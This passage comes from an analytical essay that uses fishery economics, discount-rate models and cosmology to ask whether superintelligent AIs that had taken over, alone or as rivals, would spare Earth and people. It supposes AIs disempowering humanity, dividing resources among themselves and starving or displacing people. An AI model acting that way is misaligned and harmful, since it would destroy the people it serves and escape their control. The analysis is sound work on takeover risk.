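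AIs might have advantages over oil firms. Assadi mentions cryptographic methods that could one day let a party prove a relevant fact during bargaining without revealing anything else, which would help with the obstacle that most often stopped the firms. A coalition could also force a holdout to join. In a random sample of 261 Oklahoma fields, just over half of the agreements lacked full approval, so some firms had joined against their will. Three of the four AIs in the running example hold 75% of all industry and might be able to force the fourth to join, although a war to do so could be very destructive.

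### Language models sharing a resource

Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents run by language models had to jointly manage a lake of fish, a common pasture or industrial pollution. Even with the best of the 15 models tested, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. In the rest, the agents used it until it collapsed. Hammond and colleagues link this to earlier experiments in which one agent's overuse often led the others to take more as well. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones tested.

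Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, used a simpler game. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to try to use a resource that could serve only some of them, as when several electric cars need the same few chargers. Each agent ran a small language model with 124 million to 410 million parameters. The model predicted how many agents would try in the next round based on how many had tried in recent rounds, and a program turned its prediction into a probability of trying. If the resource could serve everyone who tried, those agents gained a point and the others lost one. If too many tried, the scores were reversed.

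Johnson compared a simple population of agents with increasingly sophisticated ones, in which agents used different models, adjusted their behaviour after each round, or formed groups. The most sophisticated populations hardly ever overloaded the resource when it could serve more than about 60% of the agents. When it could serve fewer than about half, the simplest population overloaded it least, and identical agents that learned from experience overloaded it most. Such agents tend to make the same choice because they learn from the same history, so all seven may hold back in one round and try to use the resource in the next. Forming groups reduced the overloads somewhat, because two rival groups of three tended to do opposite things.

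Some agents benefited from the failure. When the resource had room for only one agent, the most sophisticated population overloaded it about 92% of the time. Yet the agents in that population that tended to follow their model's prediction won 84% of their rounds, so they had little reason to change.

The finding is narrower than Johnson's title suggests. Johnson calculated the result for the simplest population by assuming that each agent tried with a probability equal to the fraction of agents the resource could serve. With room for two out of seven, each tried two-sevenths of the time. This in effect gave every agent its fair share in advance, so part of the result is that assigned shares work better than guessing, much as they do in fisheries. The agents also couldn't negotiate, and the resource came back in full every round, so they couldn't use it up. Johnson cites another study in which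 larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse than smaller ones at the same kind of game. Newer models have replaced those too.

These experiments can't show how superintelligent AIs would behave. A weak model might overfish because it misjudges how fast fish breed, a mistake a superintelligent AI would be unlikely to make. Superintelligent AIs could also inspect each other, build machines to enforce a treaty, or attack, while the agents in these games could only decide how much to take or whether to try. The agents also couldn't use what they took to become more powerful, so a cheater never became too strong for the others to punish. The oil firms are probably better evidence. They employed competent engineers, knew that cooperation would be profitable, and still failed to cooperate, for reasons that greater intelligence might not remove.

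### An agreement that leaves people out

Even a successful agreement among AIs might not help people. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* imagined AIs agreeing on a split and forgetting to include humanity. Another participant replied that AIs could also trade with people, especially if people had AI tools of their own, and that nobody had shown why AIs would coordinate more easily with each other than with humans. But to trade, people need something the AIs want and can't just take, and AIs that people can no longer stop could take the Sahara without paying for it.

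Another commenter thought competing AIs would probably fight for a while, settle their differences, and still disempower humanity. The commenter compared them to the colonial powers, which fought each other constantly while conquering everyone else.

An agreement could still make a large difference if at least one AI cared about people. Once the AIs had securely divided the available resources, that AI could give the others part of its share in exchange for leaving Earth alone. If it valued human survival at even a millionth of all those resources, it could compensate the others many times over for their tiny losses from waiting.

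If each of four AIs independently had Redwood Research's 85% chance of caring slightly, the chance that at least one did would be 99.95%. If the AIs were all alike, the chance would be only 85%. But the other AIs might demand far more from the caring AI than they would lose by delaying, or threaten to ruin Earth unless it met their demands.

If none of the AIs cares about people, none will offer the others anything in exchange for slowing down. The fishers of Alanya limited their fishing because they wanted fish in later years. AIs that were indifferent to people would have no similar reason to keep their parts of the planet habitable, even if they had divided it between them and no longer needed to hurry.

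## What a sole owner takes into account and what it ignores

Economists have long argued that a single owner would look after a fishery without needing an agreement like the one in Alanya, because whoever owns a whole resource suffers the whole loss if they ruin it. This is probably the best-known reason to expect a sole owner to treat Earth more gently than rivals would. But the argument applies only to the parts of Earth that the owner has a use for.

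### A bay with many boats or one owner

Gordon (1954) explained overfishing in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*. When anyone may fish, boats keep joining a fishery until none of them makes a profit. A skipper deciding whether to join looks at what the average boat earns and ignores the loss to other skippers, who are left with fewer fish. Gordon's earlier survey of Prince Edward Island, in Canada, had found growing numbers of fishermen and traps, while landings had not risen for years.

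Suppose an unfished bay holds 100,000 tonnes of fish. When the stock is x tonnes, it grows each year by

growth = 0.4 × x × (1 − x / 100,000)

The stock therefore grows by almost 40% a year when it is small and not at all when it is full. Each boat costs $200,000 a year to run and catches 1% of the stock. Fish sell for $1,000 a tonne.

A boat breaks even when 1% of the stock is worth $200,000, which happens at 20,000 tonnes. New boats join as long as the bay holds more than that. The bay ends up with 32 boats, which together catch 6,400 tonnes a year. That catch is worth $6.4 million, and running the boats costs the same amount.

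A company that owned the bay could make its largest yearly profit, $6.4 million, with 16 boats, half as many as would fish there without an owner. Those boats would catch 9,600 tonnes a year because the stock would be three times as large, at 60,000 tonnes. Four more boats would raise the catch to 10,000 tonnes, the most the bay can sustain, but would lower the profit to $6 million.

The company has to wait for this profit, because it must fish less for a while before the stock recovers. Scott (1955) pointed out in *The Fishery* that sole ownership therefore isn't enough to make it fish less. According to *Tribute to Anthony Scott* (2005), written by a former co-author, Scott showed that an owner who cared only about the current season would fish just as hard as the open fleet. The outcomes differ when the owner also considers how this season's catch affects later ones. Gordon accepted the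 point and restated it a year after Scott's paper.

In the example, an owner should stop fishing the stock down when an extra tonne left in the water earns as much as the money from selling it would earn. The tonne earns money by breeding and by making the other fish easier to catch. The table shows where different owners would stop.

| Owner's discount rate | Stock it keeps (tonnes) | Yearly profit once the stock is steady |
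| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 60,000 | $6.4 million |
| 5% | 56,000 | $6.3 million |
| 40% | 37,000 | $4.3 million |
| 100% | 27,000 | $2.1 million |
| Only this season counts | 20,000 | Nothing |

### When wiping out a species pays

Even the most impatient owner leaves 20,000 tonnes in that bay, because below that level fish cost more to catch than they sell for. For other species, Clark (1973) showed in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* that an owner may make more money by killing every animal.

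Suppose a sole owner has 1,000 whales that cost almost nothing to catch, sell for $10,000 each, and increase by at most 5% a year. Catching only the yearly increase would earn the owner $500,000 a year. Killing them all would bring in $10 million at once, which at 10% interest would earn $1 million a year forever. At 2% interest it would earn only $200,000 a year, so the owner would do better to keep the whales.

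A sole owner can therefore profit from driving a species extinct if the owner's discount rate is higher than the species' maximum growth rate and the last animals are still worth more than they cost to catch. Such an owner takes the loss of the whales fully into account and still prefers the money from catching them.

Whether it is best to wipe out a slow-growing species depends heavily on the cost of catching the last animals. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, examined an earlier model in which extinction could be best, but only under unusual assumptions about harvesting. With Gordon's assumption restored, even a very slow-growing species should survive.

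Whether a sole owner drives a species to extinction also depends on the size of the starting stock. In *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser found that when an owner's benefits aren't proportional to the catch, an interest rate above the species' growth potential justifies extinction only if the stock is already small. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper (1988) found that even a patient owner may choose extinction. Some species die out once their numbers fall below a minimum, and just above it they recover so slowly that an owner does better to catch them all, even at a low discount rate, provided that the last animals are still profitable to catch.

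Cropper notes that open fishing may have brought the stock so low. Similarly, an AI that became Earth's sole owner after a long race might inherit forests and seas too damaged to be worth restoring, even if it would have looked after healthy ones.

### The living world as an investment

An AI would compare forests with its own factories, much as the whale owner compares whales with a bank account. In the running example, the factories double every year, a 100% return. After ten years, a forest that grows 3% a year is about a third larger, while the factories have multiplied about a thousandfold. Clark's condition on growth rates therefore holds by a wide margin while the expansion lasts.

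Even a perfectly patient AI can have a high discount rate, because an owner who doesn't mind waiting will still sell a slow-growing asset to buy a faster-growing one. The AI might regret having cleared its forests once its industry had filled all the space it could reach and stopped growing, since the forests' 3% a year would then be a respectable return.

This comparison probably overstates how well the living world would fare, because it assumes that the AI wants wood and fish. If it doesn't, it has no reason to catch any fish, but it may still want the bay. A company with a discount rate of 5% would value the fishery's steady profits at about $127 million, so it would cover the water with solar panels only if they were worth more than that. An AI that wants neither the fish nor the money from selling them would gain nothing from the fishery, so it would prefer almost any other use of the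 bay. It might want to study some of the species, but it could probably do so with frozen samples.

### Damage to the owner and damage to others

Suppose the boats also leak oil into a village's drinking water. When anyone may fish, each skipper ignores both the oil and how much his fishing reduces the other boats' catch. A company that buys the whole bay takes the reduced catch into account, because all the fish are now its own, but it has no new reason to take the oil into account. The villagers may still get cleaner water, since 16 boats leak less than 32, but only because the most profitable fleet happens to be smaller than the old one. If it were larger, their water would get worse.

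Ownership corrects only the damage that falls on the owner. Karpoff (2021) makes a related point about overuse, which earlier economists traced to rights that don't exclude other users. Exclusive rights remove that cause, but they protect only the holder. If an AI has exclusive control of the planet, people have no rights that it needs to respect.

Waste heat is a good test because it harms both machines and people. Rival AIs' factories share one atmosphere, so each AI's heat slows down everyone's machines. Suppose that a machine's output falls in a straight line as the planet warms, reaching zero at M degrees of warming. An AI deciding whether to build another factory counts the slowdown this causes in its own machines and ignores the slowdown in its rivals'. If there are n equal AIs and each takes the others' industry as given, they stop building when

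warming = M × n / (n + 1)

A sole owner takes the whole slowdown into account and stops at half of M. Four rivals continue to four-fifths of M. They run more machines than the sole owner but together produce 36% less. They would accept still more heat if a bigger industry also helped them claim unclaimed asteroids.

| Warming at which machines stop working | Where a sole owner stops | Where four rivals stop |
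| --- | --- | --- |
| 10°C | 5°C | 8°C |
| 20°C | 10°C | 16°C |
| 100°C | 50°C | 80°C |

Suppose, for illustration, that people die out at 12°C of warming. If machines fail at 10°C, people survive under either a single owner or competing AIs, and if machines fail at 100°C, they die under both. If machines fail at 20°C, people survive only under a single owner, and only because the temperature that suits the machines happens to be one that people can survive. Actual machines are probably closer to the 100°C case, since engineers already build electronics that work in heat that would kill a person.

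A sole owner might also prefer a colder planet than people do, because computers and power stations generally work more efficiently in cooler surroundings. It might therefore be content to let Earth freeze in the shadow of its solar collectors.

The number of owners affects how hot Earth gets before the warming stops, but it doesn't directly affect when people start dying. If a sole owner and four rivals start with the same total industry and all double it every year, they will warm Earth by 12°C on the same day, however much industry that takes. If machines fail at 100°C, the sole owner reaches its stopping point about two years later, and the rivals reach theirs about eight months after that. People gain time only if the sole owner grows more slowly or puts its hottest industry somewhere else, and it would need its own reasons to do either.

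### Could competition protect people?

The analysis so far has assumed that the AI loses nothing when people are harmed. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) instead models an AI that wants something people produce, such as the zinc they mine. The AI gives human welfare no weight, and no government can punish it. The paper concludes that people would be better off with competing AIs than with a single one.

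Under competition, each AI controls its own territory, and people can move some of their production to a rival's. An AI that takes all the zinc gets a large amount, S, in the first year. Many people then leave, and it gets only s in each later year. An AI that takes a moderate amount, T, can do so every year because people stay. With δ again standing for how much it values next year's gains relative to this year's, taking the moderate amount pays when

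δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s)

With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, δ must be at least 0.5.

A monopolist faces the same condition. People can't leave it, but they have less reason to mine zinc once it has taken everything, so its income still falls. Thompson therefore expects a patient monopolist to tax people without ruining them. He expects AIs to be patient because they can make backups and have no natural lifespan. People are worse off than under competition, because they have nowhere to go if the AI turns out to be impatient. An impatient monopolist behaves much like Scott's owner who cares only about the current season.

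Thompson extends the argument to pollution and concludes that a patient monopolist would choose a sustainable level. The same reasoning should apply to heat. If people stop mining when the planet gets too hot, the AI loses zinc, so heat that harms people also harms the AI.

The rivals in this model aren't in a race, because each is secure in its own territory. They compete for people and have no deserts or asteroids left to grab. AIs in a race are closer to the paper's bleakest case, in which many AIs have only weak claims to what people own and each may get a single chance to take it. People can then protect themselves by producing only enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance and wait for delivery. It will do so if

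β ≥ I / E

where E is what it gains from the trade, I is what it gains by ignoring people and doing something else, and β is the value it places on receiving the zinc later relative to receiving it now. If the trade is worth 8 and ignoring people is worth 6, β must be at least 0.75.

Threatening to stop production might work against an AI that wants zinc, but it wouldn't work against one that wants the fields where people grow their food, because those fields already exist.

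### When AIs need nothing from people

The argument depends on the AI earning less after it has driven people away. Suppose it puts machines on the land they leave, and these bring in 7 a year. The AI then gets 10 in the first year and 7 in every later year, compared with 6 a year from taxing people. The threshold above which δ makes the AI hold back rises from 0.5 to 1.33, but δ is always below 1, so no amount of patience would be enough.

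Thompson replies that, because of comparative advantage, even an AI that was better than people at everything might leave them the mundane work, since its computing power would have more valuable uses. But people need land and energy, and an AI could use both to make more computing power. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that the economics writer Noah Smith, who makes a similar case for human jobs, concedes that if energy can be turned into computing, it could be profitable to starve people and build more AI.

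In Mohseni's own model, an AI and humanity divide a fixed amount of resources. Without people, the AI can still produce a fraction θ of what it could produce with their help. It therefore gains from their help only if they receive less than the remaining fraction, 1 − θ, of the resources. Let x be the share that people need to live as well as they did before AI. An indifferent AI that people can't threaten will leave them that well off only if

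x < 1 − θ

Suppose AI has made resources ten times as productive in human hands, so people need only a tenth of them. If θ is 0.8, the AI could give people up to a fifth of the resources and still gain. If θ is 0.95, it would give them at most a twentieth, which is half of what they need, and if θ is 1, it would give them nothing. The AI's overall capability doesn't appear in the condition, because greater capability raises its output with and without people in the same proportion.

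Mohseni agrees that competition can help people while AIs still need them. If several AIs want people's help and people can work with only one, the AIs will outbid each other until people receive the entire 1 − θ. If θ is 0.8, people would get a fifth of all resources, twice what they need. A single AI with overwhelming bargaining power might give them only enough to keep them working, perhaps a twentieth. But once θ reaches 1, no AI has any reason to bid, no matter how many there are. Mohseni adds that copies of one model might bargain as a single party.

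People might also struggle to use their leverage. Thompson treats humanity as one party that can threaten to stop producing. But in Mohseni's model, groups of people who can all supply the same thing undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A threat to withhold zinc would work only if nearly everyone who could mine it kept refusing to supply it.

Competition can even make things worse when some AIs care about people. Suppose those AIs leave people a tenth of their resources, while selfish AIs keep everything and so grow faster. In Mohseni's model, the selfish AIs spread unless their expected penalty is at least a tenth of their resources. If monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and take 15% of the resources of each one caught, the expected penalty is 7.5%, so the selfish AIs still spread.

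An AI that needed nothing from people might leave them alone. Thompson suggests that people could pay such an AI to do less harm, and that they would pay more to avoid worse harm. But people would again have nothing to offer that the AI wanted and couldn't simply take. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what they had. But an AI whose goals had no upper limit would want their land, energy and materials too. Mohseni mentions that most of America's horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Farmers had nothing against the animals, but the animals' work was no longer worth the feed and pasture they needed.

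The two papers differ on whether people produce something worth more to an AI than the land, energy and tolerable climate they use up. Thompson's main results depend on this being true. Mohseni assumes that it stops being true as AIs become more capable, and gives two developments that would end AIs' dependence on people: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the entire supply chain for computing.

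AIs that can run mines, power stations and factories without human help have probably passed that point, so Mohseni's model fits them better. Thompson's model may still describe earlier years, when even an indifferent AI would have a reason to keep its human workers alive and their surroundings habitable. After that point, an indifferent sole owner would put off using Earth only if the delay suited its own plans.

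## What waiting costs a sole owner

A sole owner that postpones its expansion loses no galaxies to rivals, but it still loses some to the expansion of space. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how fast this happens. Light leaving Earth today could eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light years. Light leaving next year could reach only those within a radius about one light year smaller. In proportion, a sphere's volume shrinks three times as fast as its radius, so the share lost each year is

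3 × 1 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord rounds this to one part in five billion, or about three galaxies a year out of some 20 billion. The proportion is nearly the same for any spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 10^22 stars in the reachable universe.

| Delay to the whole expansion | Share of the reachable universe lost | Stars lost |
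| --- | --- | --- |
| One month | 1 in 60 billion | 170 billion |
| One year | 1 in 5 billion | 2 trillion |
| One century | 1 in 50 million | 200 trillion |
| One million years | 1 in 5,000 | 2 × 10^18 |

Losing 1% would take about 50 million years. Ord concludes that people have no reason to rush either. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster, or the venture more likely to succeed, by one part in five billion. He had already used this yearly figure in *The precipice* (2020) to argue against rushing into intergalactic travel.

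The calculation assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts. If it didn't, galaxies might never become permanently unreachable, and a sole owner would lose even less by waiting.

While it waits, the owner also loses the light its stars give off. The sun has about five billion years left, so an AI that could get energy only from sunlight would lose roughly one five-billionth of the sun's remaining output each year. This loss would matter little to a more advanced AI that could get energy from black holes. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into starlight, whereas Ord points out that matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7% of its mass as light.

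These losses are small even though the industry doubles every year, because a pause permanently loses only what moves out of reach in the meantime. An owner that pauses for a month has 5.6% less industry at every later moment of its growth than it would otherwise have had. But growth stops when no space is left to fill, and an industry that is a month late fills the same space a month later.

### How long keeping Earth livable would take

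How much a sole owner loses by sparing people therefore depends on how long keeping Earth livable would delay its expansion. Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He thought that people who expect AI to improve extremely abruptly should guess hours or days. Redwood Research thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

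Both estimates are guesses rather than results from a model of how AI industry would grow. Christiano said the answer depended heavily on how the arrival of powerful AI unfolded. Redwood Research describes its notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

The guesses could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion much. Redwood Research estimates the loss at well under a billionth of all the resources the AIs could eventually reach, and an owner would have to wait five years to lose a billionth. Christiano's range, from a billionth down to a trillionth, corresponds to delays from five years down to two days. He said a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. On that scale, a month's delay would cost about $1,700 a year out of everything people produce.

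If industry doubles every year and early shares are permanent, an AI in a two-way race that pauses for the same month loses 1.4% of everything, more than 800 million times what the sole owner loses. Even if only a thousandth of that loss were permanent, it would still be over 800,000 times the sole owner's loss.

A one-month delay for the owner could also give people much more than a month. If its industry can grow elsewhere, the owner could leave Earth alone for a century and still launch its probes only a month late. During that century it would go without Earth's land, matter and sunlight, which are a minute part of the solar system's resources. In that case, nearly all of the owner's loss would come at the start, when most of its industry is still on Earth.

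### An impatient owner

The price rises enormously if the owner's discount rate is above zero. At a yearly rate r, an owner that gets everything d years late loses this fraction of the value:

loss = 1 − 1 / (1 + r)^d

| Discount rate | Loss from a month's delay | From a year's | From a century's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 in 60 billion | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 million |
| 0.001% | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% |
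| 1% | 0.08% | 1% | 63% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 99% |

A sole owner that discounts the future at 5% a year, a rate many companies would consider low, loses about 240 million times as much from a month's delay as a perfectly patient owner does. That is more than a quarter of what the AI in the race loses. So an impatient sole owner has almost as strong a reason to hurry as a racing AI, even though it has no competitors.

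To a sole owner that discounts the future at 5% a year, a star it reaches in a thousand years is worth less than 10^−21 of one it has today. Such an owner has almost no interest in other galaxies, or even in most of this one. It cares far more about what it can use in the next few decades, and early on, much of that is on Earth.

Redwood Research makes an exception to its argument for AIs that would lose much more than one part in a million by waiting a month. A discount rate of only about 0.0012% a year produces a loss of one part in a million per month, so even a very slightly impatient AI could fall under the exception.

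*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) gives several reasons to expect advanced civilizations to have very low discount rates, and some of these reasons also apply to AIs. People discount the future partly because they may not live to see it, and a secure civilization faces less of that risk. High discount rates also discourage projects that take millions of years, so whoever carries out such projects is probably patient. A mind running on a computer could also pause itself until the reward arrived and experience no wait.

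Redwood Research adds that impatience makes a takeover less likely. An impatient AI values a late reward less and has more reason to accept a deal that people offer now. If so, an AI that becomes the sole owner is more likely to be patient than an AI chosen at random. But this is only a tendency, and Christiano thought unusual preferences, including a high discount rate, were a more likely reason for an AI to kill people than complete indifference.

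### Why a low price may not be enough

Even a patient owner would lose something by waiting, and it would get nothing in return if it were indifferent to life on Earth. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument about sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Seen from the sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the sky. An AI that enclosed the sun in solar collectors could keep Earth lit by leaving a hole and giving up that fraction of the sun's energy. Yudkowsky compared this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77. Being able to afford it easily would not give Arnault a reason to pay.

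Yudkowsky also explained why a rich owner can't be generous with every small sum. If Arnault gave $77 to one cause after another, he would run out of money before reaching three billion causes, and there are far more than three billion things he could spend it on. Sparing Earth would likewise take only a small share of an AI's resources, but so would countless other things, so something in the AI's goals would have to single Earth out.

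Leaving a hole to keep Earth lit would sacrifice even less than Yudkowsky's fraction suggests. An industry that doubles every year would make up a shortfall of 4.5 × 10^−10 in about a fiftieth of a second, during which a little over a thousand stars move out of reach. An AI that cares nothing for people would still prefer those stars to a lit Earth. Slowing construction on Earth's surface by a month would put over a hundred million times as many stars out of reach.

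Several readers objected to the comparison with Arnault. One pointed out that he has given large sums to charity, so it would have been right to expect him to spare a little for the less fortunate. Another thought people were asking only to keep what they already had, which even a selfish person might grant. Both objections rely on the owner's sympathy or respect for people. They are good reasons to doubt that an AI would be completely indifferent, but they don't show that an indifferent one would wait.

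Christiano's reply to Soares also focuses on the AI's preferences. He argued that waiting would lose the AI so little that even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh the loss. A patient owner would wait a month if it valued people's survival at more than one part in 60 billion of the total value at stake. The small size of the loss therefore matters a great deal if the AI cares slightly about people's survival, but not if it is indifferent.

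Inattention wouldn't save people either. Redwood Research observes that people and organizations hardly ever act on very small priorities, even when doing so would take few resources, and thinks an AI might slightly prefer people to live but never act on that preference. An AI that builds wherever building is convenient doesn't need to make a special decision to use Earth, but it would need to make one to leave a hole in its collectors or keep its factories off farmland.

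### Keeping the choice open

An indifferent owner might still wait for its own benefit, because it could build later but couldn't bring back the living planet after covering Earth with industry. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that delaying an irreversible choice has a value of its own when the decision-maker expects to learn more.

Suppose that the owner sees a probability p that an undamaged Earth will turn out to be worth V, measured as a share of everything it could own. A month's delay would let it find out, and building now would destroy whatever was there. Waiting pays if

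p × V > 1 / 60 billion

If p is one in a thousand, V has to be more than one part in 60 million. That is a tiny share of the universe, but it comes to about 170 trillion stars, so a few species that were merely interesting wouldn't justify the delay. The discovery would have to be useful nearly everywhere, as knowledge can be, because the owner could apply it in every galaxy it reached. If studying living ecosystems improved what the AI did in each galaxy by one part in 60 billion, the research would be worth a month's delay.

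In a race against an equal, waiting the same month would lose the AI 1.4%, so p × V would have to exceed 0.014 to justify the delay. If p is one in a thousand, even a discovery worth as much as the entire reachable universe would not be enough. Economists such as Steven Grenadier have likewise found, using option models, that competition reduces the value of waiting to invest. The possibility of learning something therefore gives an indifferent AI a reason to treat Earth differently when it has no rivals, as Argument A requires.

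The time this reason would give people depends on what the AI still has to learn. It could sequence genomes, scan brains, freeze samples and record how animals behave. A superintelligent AI with millions of robots might finish this work in a few years, and afterwards it would have little to gain from keeping the originals alive. It might also learn faster by dissecting an ecosystem than by watching it.

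Arrow and Fisher's reasoning also fits this case less well than it fits the decision whether to dam a valley. A government can usually build the same dam a year later, but an AI that waits permanently loses some galaxies, so both waiting and transforming Earth cause irreversible losses. The argument favours leaving Earth alone only because the loss from waiting is so small.

### Buyers, judges and simulations

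An undamaged Earth might also be worth something to someone other than the AI. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay compared it to an inherited work of art that costs a dollar a year to store. Even an heir who doesn't like the work will keep it if there is a small chance that a buyer will turn up. The AI's buyer would be an alien civilization, or an AI built by one.

The painting in this analogy needs only a corner of the house, but people need a habitable planet or an artificial substitute. An AI could keep records of people instead. Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. A buyer who was satisfied with brain states wouldn't need people to go on living on Earth until the sale. The prospect of a sale is therefore a clearer reason to make good copies than to delay transforming Earth.

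The same commenter suggested that sparing people would take few resources and would show others that an AI could be trusted, since killing its creators would look like a betrayal. An AI might need millions of years to be sure that no other powerful AI was close enough to care, so this motive could last much longer than scientific curiosity. One reader objected that an AI known for helping those who can't help it in return might look easy to exploit. Another asked why a later AI should treat people better than the earlier AI models it had also replaced.

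Christiano mentioned the stranger possibility that an AI might spare people out of self-interest because it thought it might be in a simulation. People who survived, perhaps in another branch of a quantum multiverse, could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had taken over, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. Soares found arguments of this sort relatively implausible and said they weren't a good basis for hope. A sole owner would need very little confidence in them to wait a month, because it would lose so little by waiting. But it would have to think that the simulators rewarded kindness and that their reward was worth having.

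### Waiting for a colder universe

A patient AI might gain vastly more by waiting than it could lose. Computers that erase information have to get rid of heat, and the minimum energy for erasing one bit is

energy = k × T × ln 2

where T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat and k is a constant of nature. The faint radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as the universe expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor some 10^30 times colder. Sandberg and colleagues argued that a civilization that wanted as much computation as possible should therefore save its energy until then. They called this aestivation, the word for an animal sleeping through a hot summer, and proposed it as an explanation for why nobody has seen any aliens.

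If the full gain were achievable, the energy in Earth's mass would eventually power more computation than the observable universe could power today. In practice the gain would be smaller, because quantum effects cause errors that cooling can't eliminate. Sandberg and colleagues thought that a more realistic machine would run at about a hundred-millionth of a degree above absolute zero. At that temperature, each unit of energy would still power hundreds of millions of times more computation than it does now.

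Waiting suits a sole owner better than rivals, because one impatient rival could start using up everyone's resources. Sandberg and colleagues assume a civilization that has solved its coordination problems and can defend its territory against outsiders.

Waiting could also be good for people, at least after the owner has finished expanding. An average star loses only about 0.07% of its mass as energy over its lifetime, so Sandberg and colleagues concluded that a civilization able to turn mass into energy needn't stop its stars from shining or catch their light. An AI that reasoned this way would not need to enclose the sun. People could live for a very long time on the sunlight it didn't collect, while it kept the planet's matter in reserve.

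### The case against aestivation

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argued in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that a civilization gains nothing by postponing its computations at this stage. Hanson is also the economist who described the burning of the cosmic commons.

Their objection is that Sandberg and colleagues implicitly assumed a computer has to release its heat into the radiation of space. Doing that now does waste an opportunity if space will be colder later, but the computer could instead release its heat into matter that the civilization controls. Suppose the civilization has a hot rock and a cool one. An engine running between them can power the erasure of bits, with the cool rock absorbing the heat, until the rocks reach the same temperature. The civilization gets the same number of erasures whether it starts today or in a trillion years,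 because the number depends on how far the rocks are from equilibrium with each other, not on how cold space is.

The universe today is full of matter far from equilibrium, such as hot stars next to cold planets. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting starts to pay only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to an even temperature. At that point the only difference left to exploit is between the matter and space. If the matter is R times as hot as space, the number of bits it can still erase is proportional to

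R − 1 − ln R

When R is 100, this is about 94, and it rises to about 992 if the civilization waits until space is ten times colder. So waiting is eventually worthwhile, but only after the civilization has used everything else.

The objection looks sound. Bennett and colleagues checked with Sandberg that they had summarized the original argument fairly, and they identified the assumption that produces the enormous gain. They were cautious about the very distant future, where their model leaves out the falling density of radiation and the limits of insulation. They weren't sure that waiting would still bring any benefit in a more realistic model.

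Bennett and colleagues reach a conclusion that is worse for people than Sandberg's. A cooling universe gives a civilization an extra reason to take control of matter, including matter with no energy left in it. With a little inert material, it could build an insulated container, trap some of today's background radiation inside, and use that as another place to put heat. Earth's crust would therefore be useful even to an AI that couldn't use it as fuel. Bennett and colleagues add that the reasoning applies to any project that requires work, such as rearranging a galaxy as art, so an AI with little interest in computation would have the same incentive.

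### Patient owners that build early

In both accounts, the owner expands before going dormant. Sandberg's civilization first takes control of its territory and leaves machines to guard it. The owner in Bennett and colleagues' account has no reason to go dormant until it controls everything. For a patient owner, even galaxies billions of years away may be worth claiming.

A patient owner may also have reasons to move matter long before using it. In about 150 billion years, according to Ord, the expansion of space will cut this galaxy and its neighbours off from the rest, leaving 55 galaxies out of the 20 billion now in reach. An AI that wanted its resources in one place for some very long project would have to gather them before then. Sandberg and colleagues estimated that a civilization able to use every kind of matter as fuel could collect about 2,700 times the mass of a large cluster of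 galaxies, though doing so would use up more than nine-tenths of the matter within reach. They also considered breaking up gas clouds to stop heavy stars from forming, because such stars collapse into black holes and take useful matter with them. An owner might do all this hundreds of billions of years before using any of the matter for computation.

None of these projects has to begin this century. The probes are more urgent, since the owner loses about three galaxies for each year it takes to launch them. Sandberg and Armstrong found in earlier work that the resources of one solar system would be enough to send probes to nearly every star system in a large part of the visible universe, and that the effort would need few resources and little time at each system along the way. Most planets might therefore have very little industry for a very long time. The heavy construction would take place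 where the probes were built, which for an AI made by people would be our own solar system.

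## Whether Earth would be used first because it is nearest

An AI made by people would start with factories on Earth, and everything it built later would descend from them. If industry doubles every year, a factory that opens in the first year has about a thousand descendants ten years later, so a sole owner that wants to grow has a reason to put its first machines where they could start making more machines soonest. In argument B, that place is Earth's surface, which already has mines, power lines and chip plants, so people would lose the planet early however many AIs owned it.

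Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the greater resources of space wouldn't by themselves protect Earth, since an AI could harvest both. Harvesting the living world would only have to yield more energy than it used. He recalled, without rechecking the figure, that burning a square metre of living things yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same ground. Burning every forest and field would therefore give an AI a one-time gain of roughly ten days of sunlight. Christiano called this a rounding error compared with the time an AI would lose by keeping Earth livable.

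Soares's point is a good guide to what an indifferent AI would eventually do, but it doesn't settle which place the AI would use first. In the early years, a robot building a power station in Nevada can't also be digging on the Moon, so the owner has to send each robot where it will add the most.

### The cheapest deposit first

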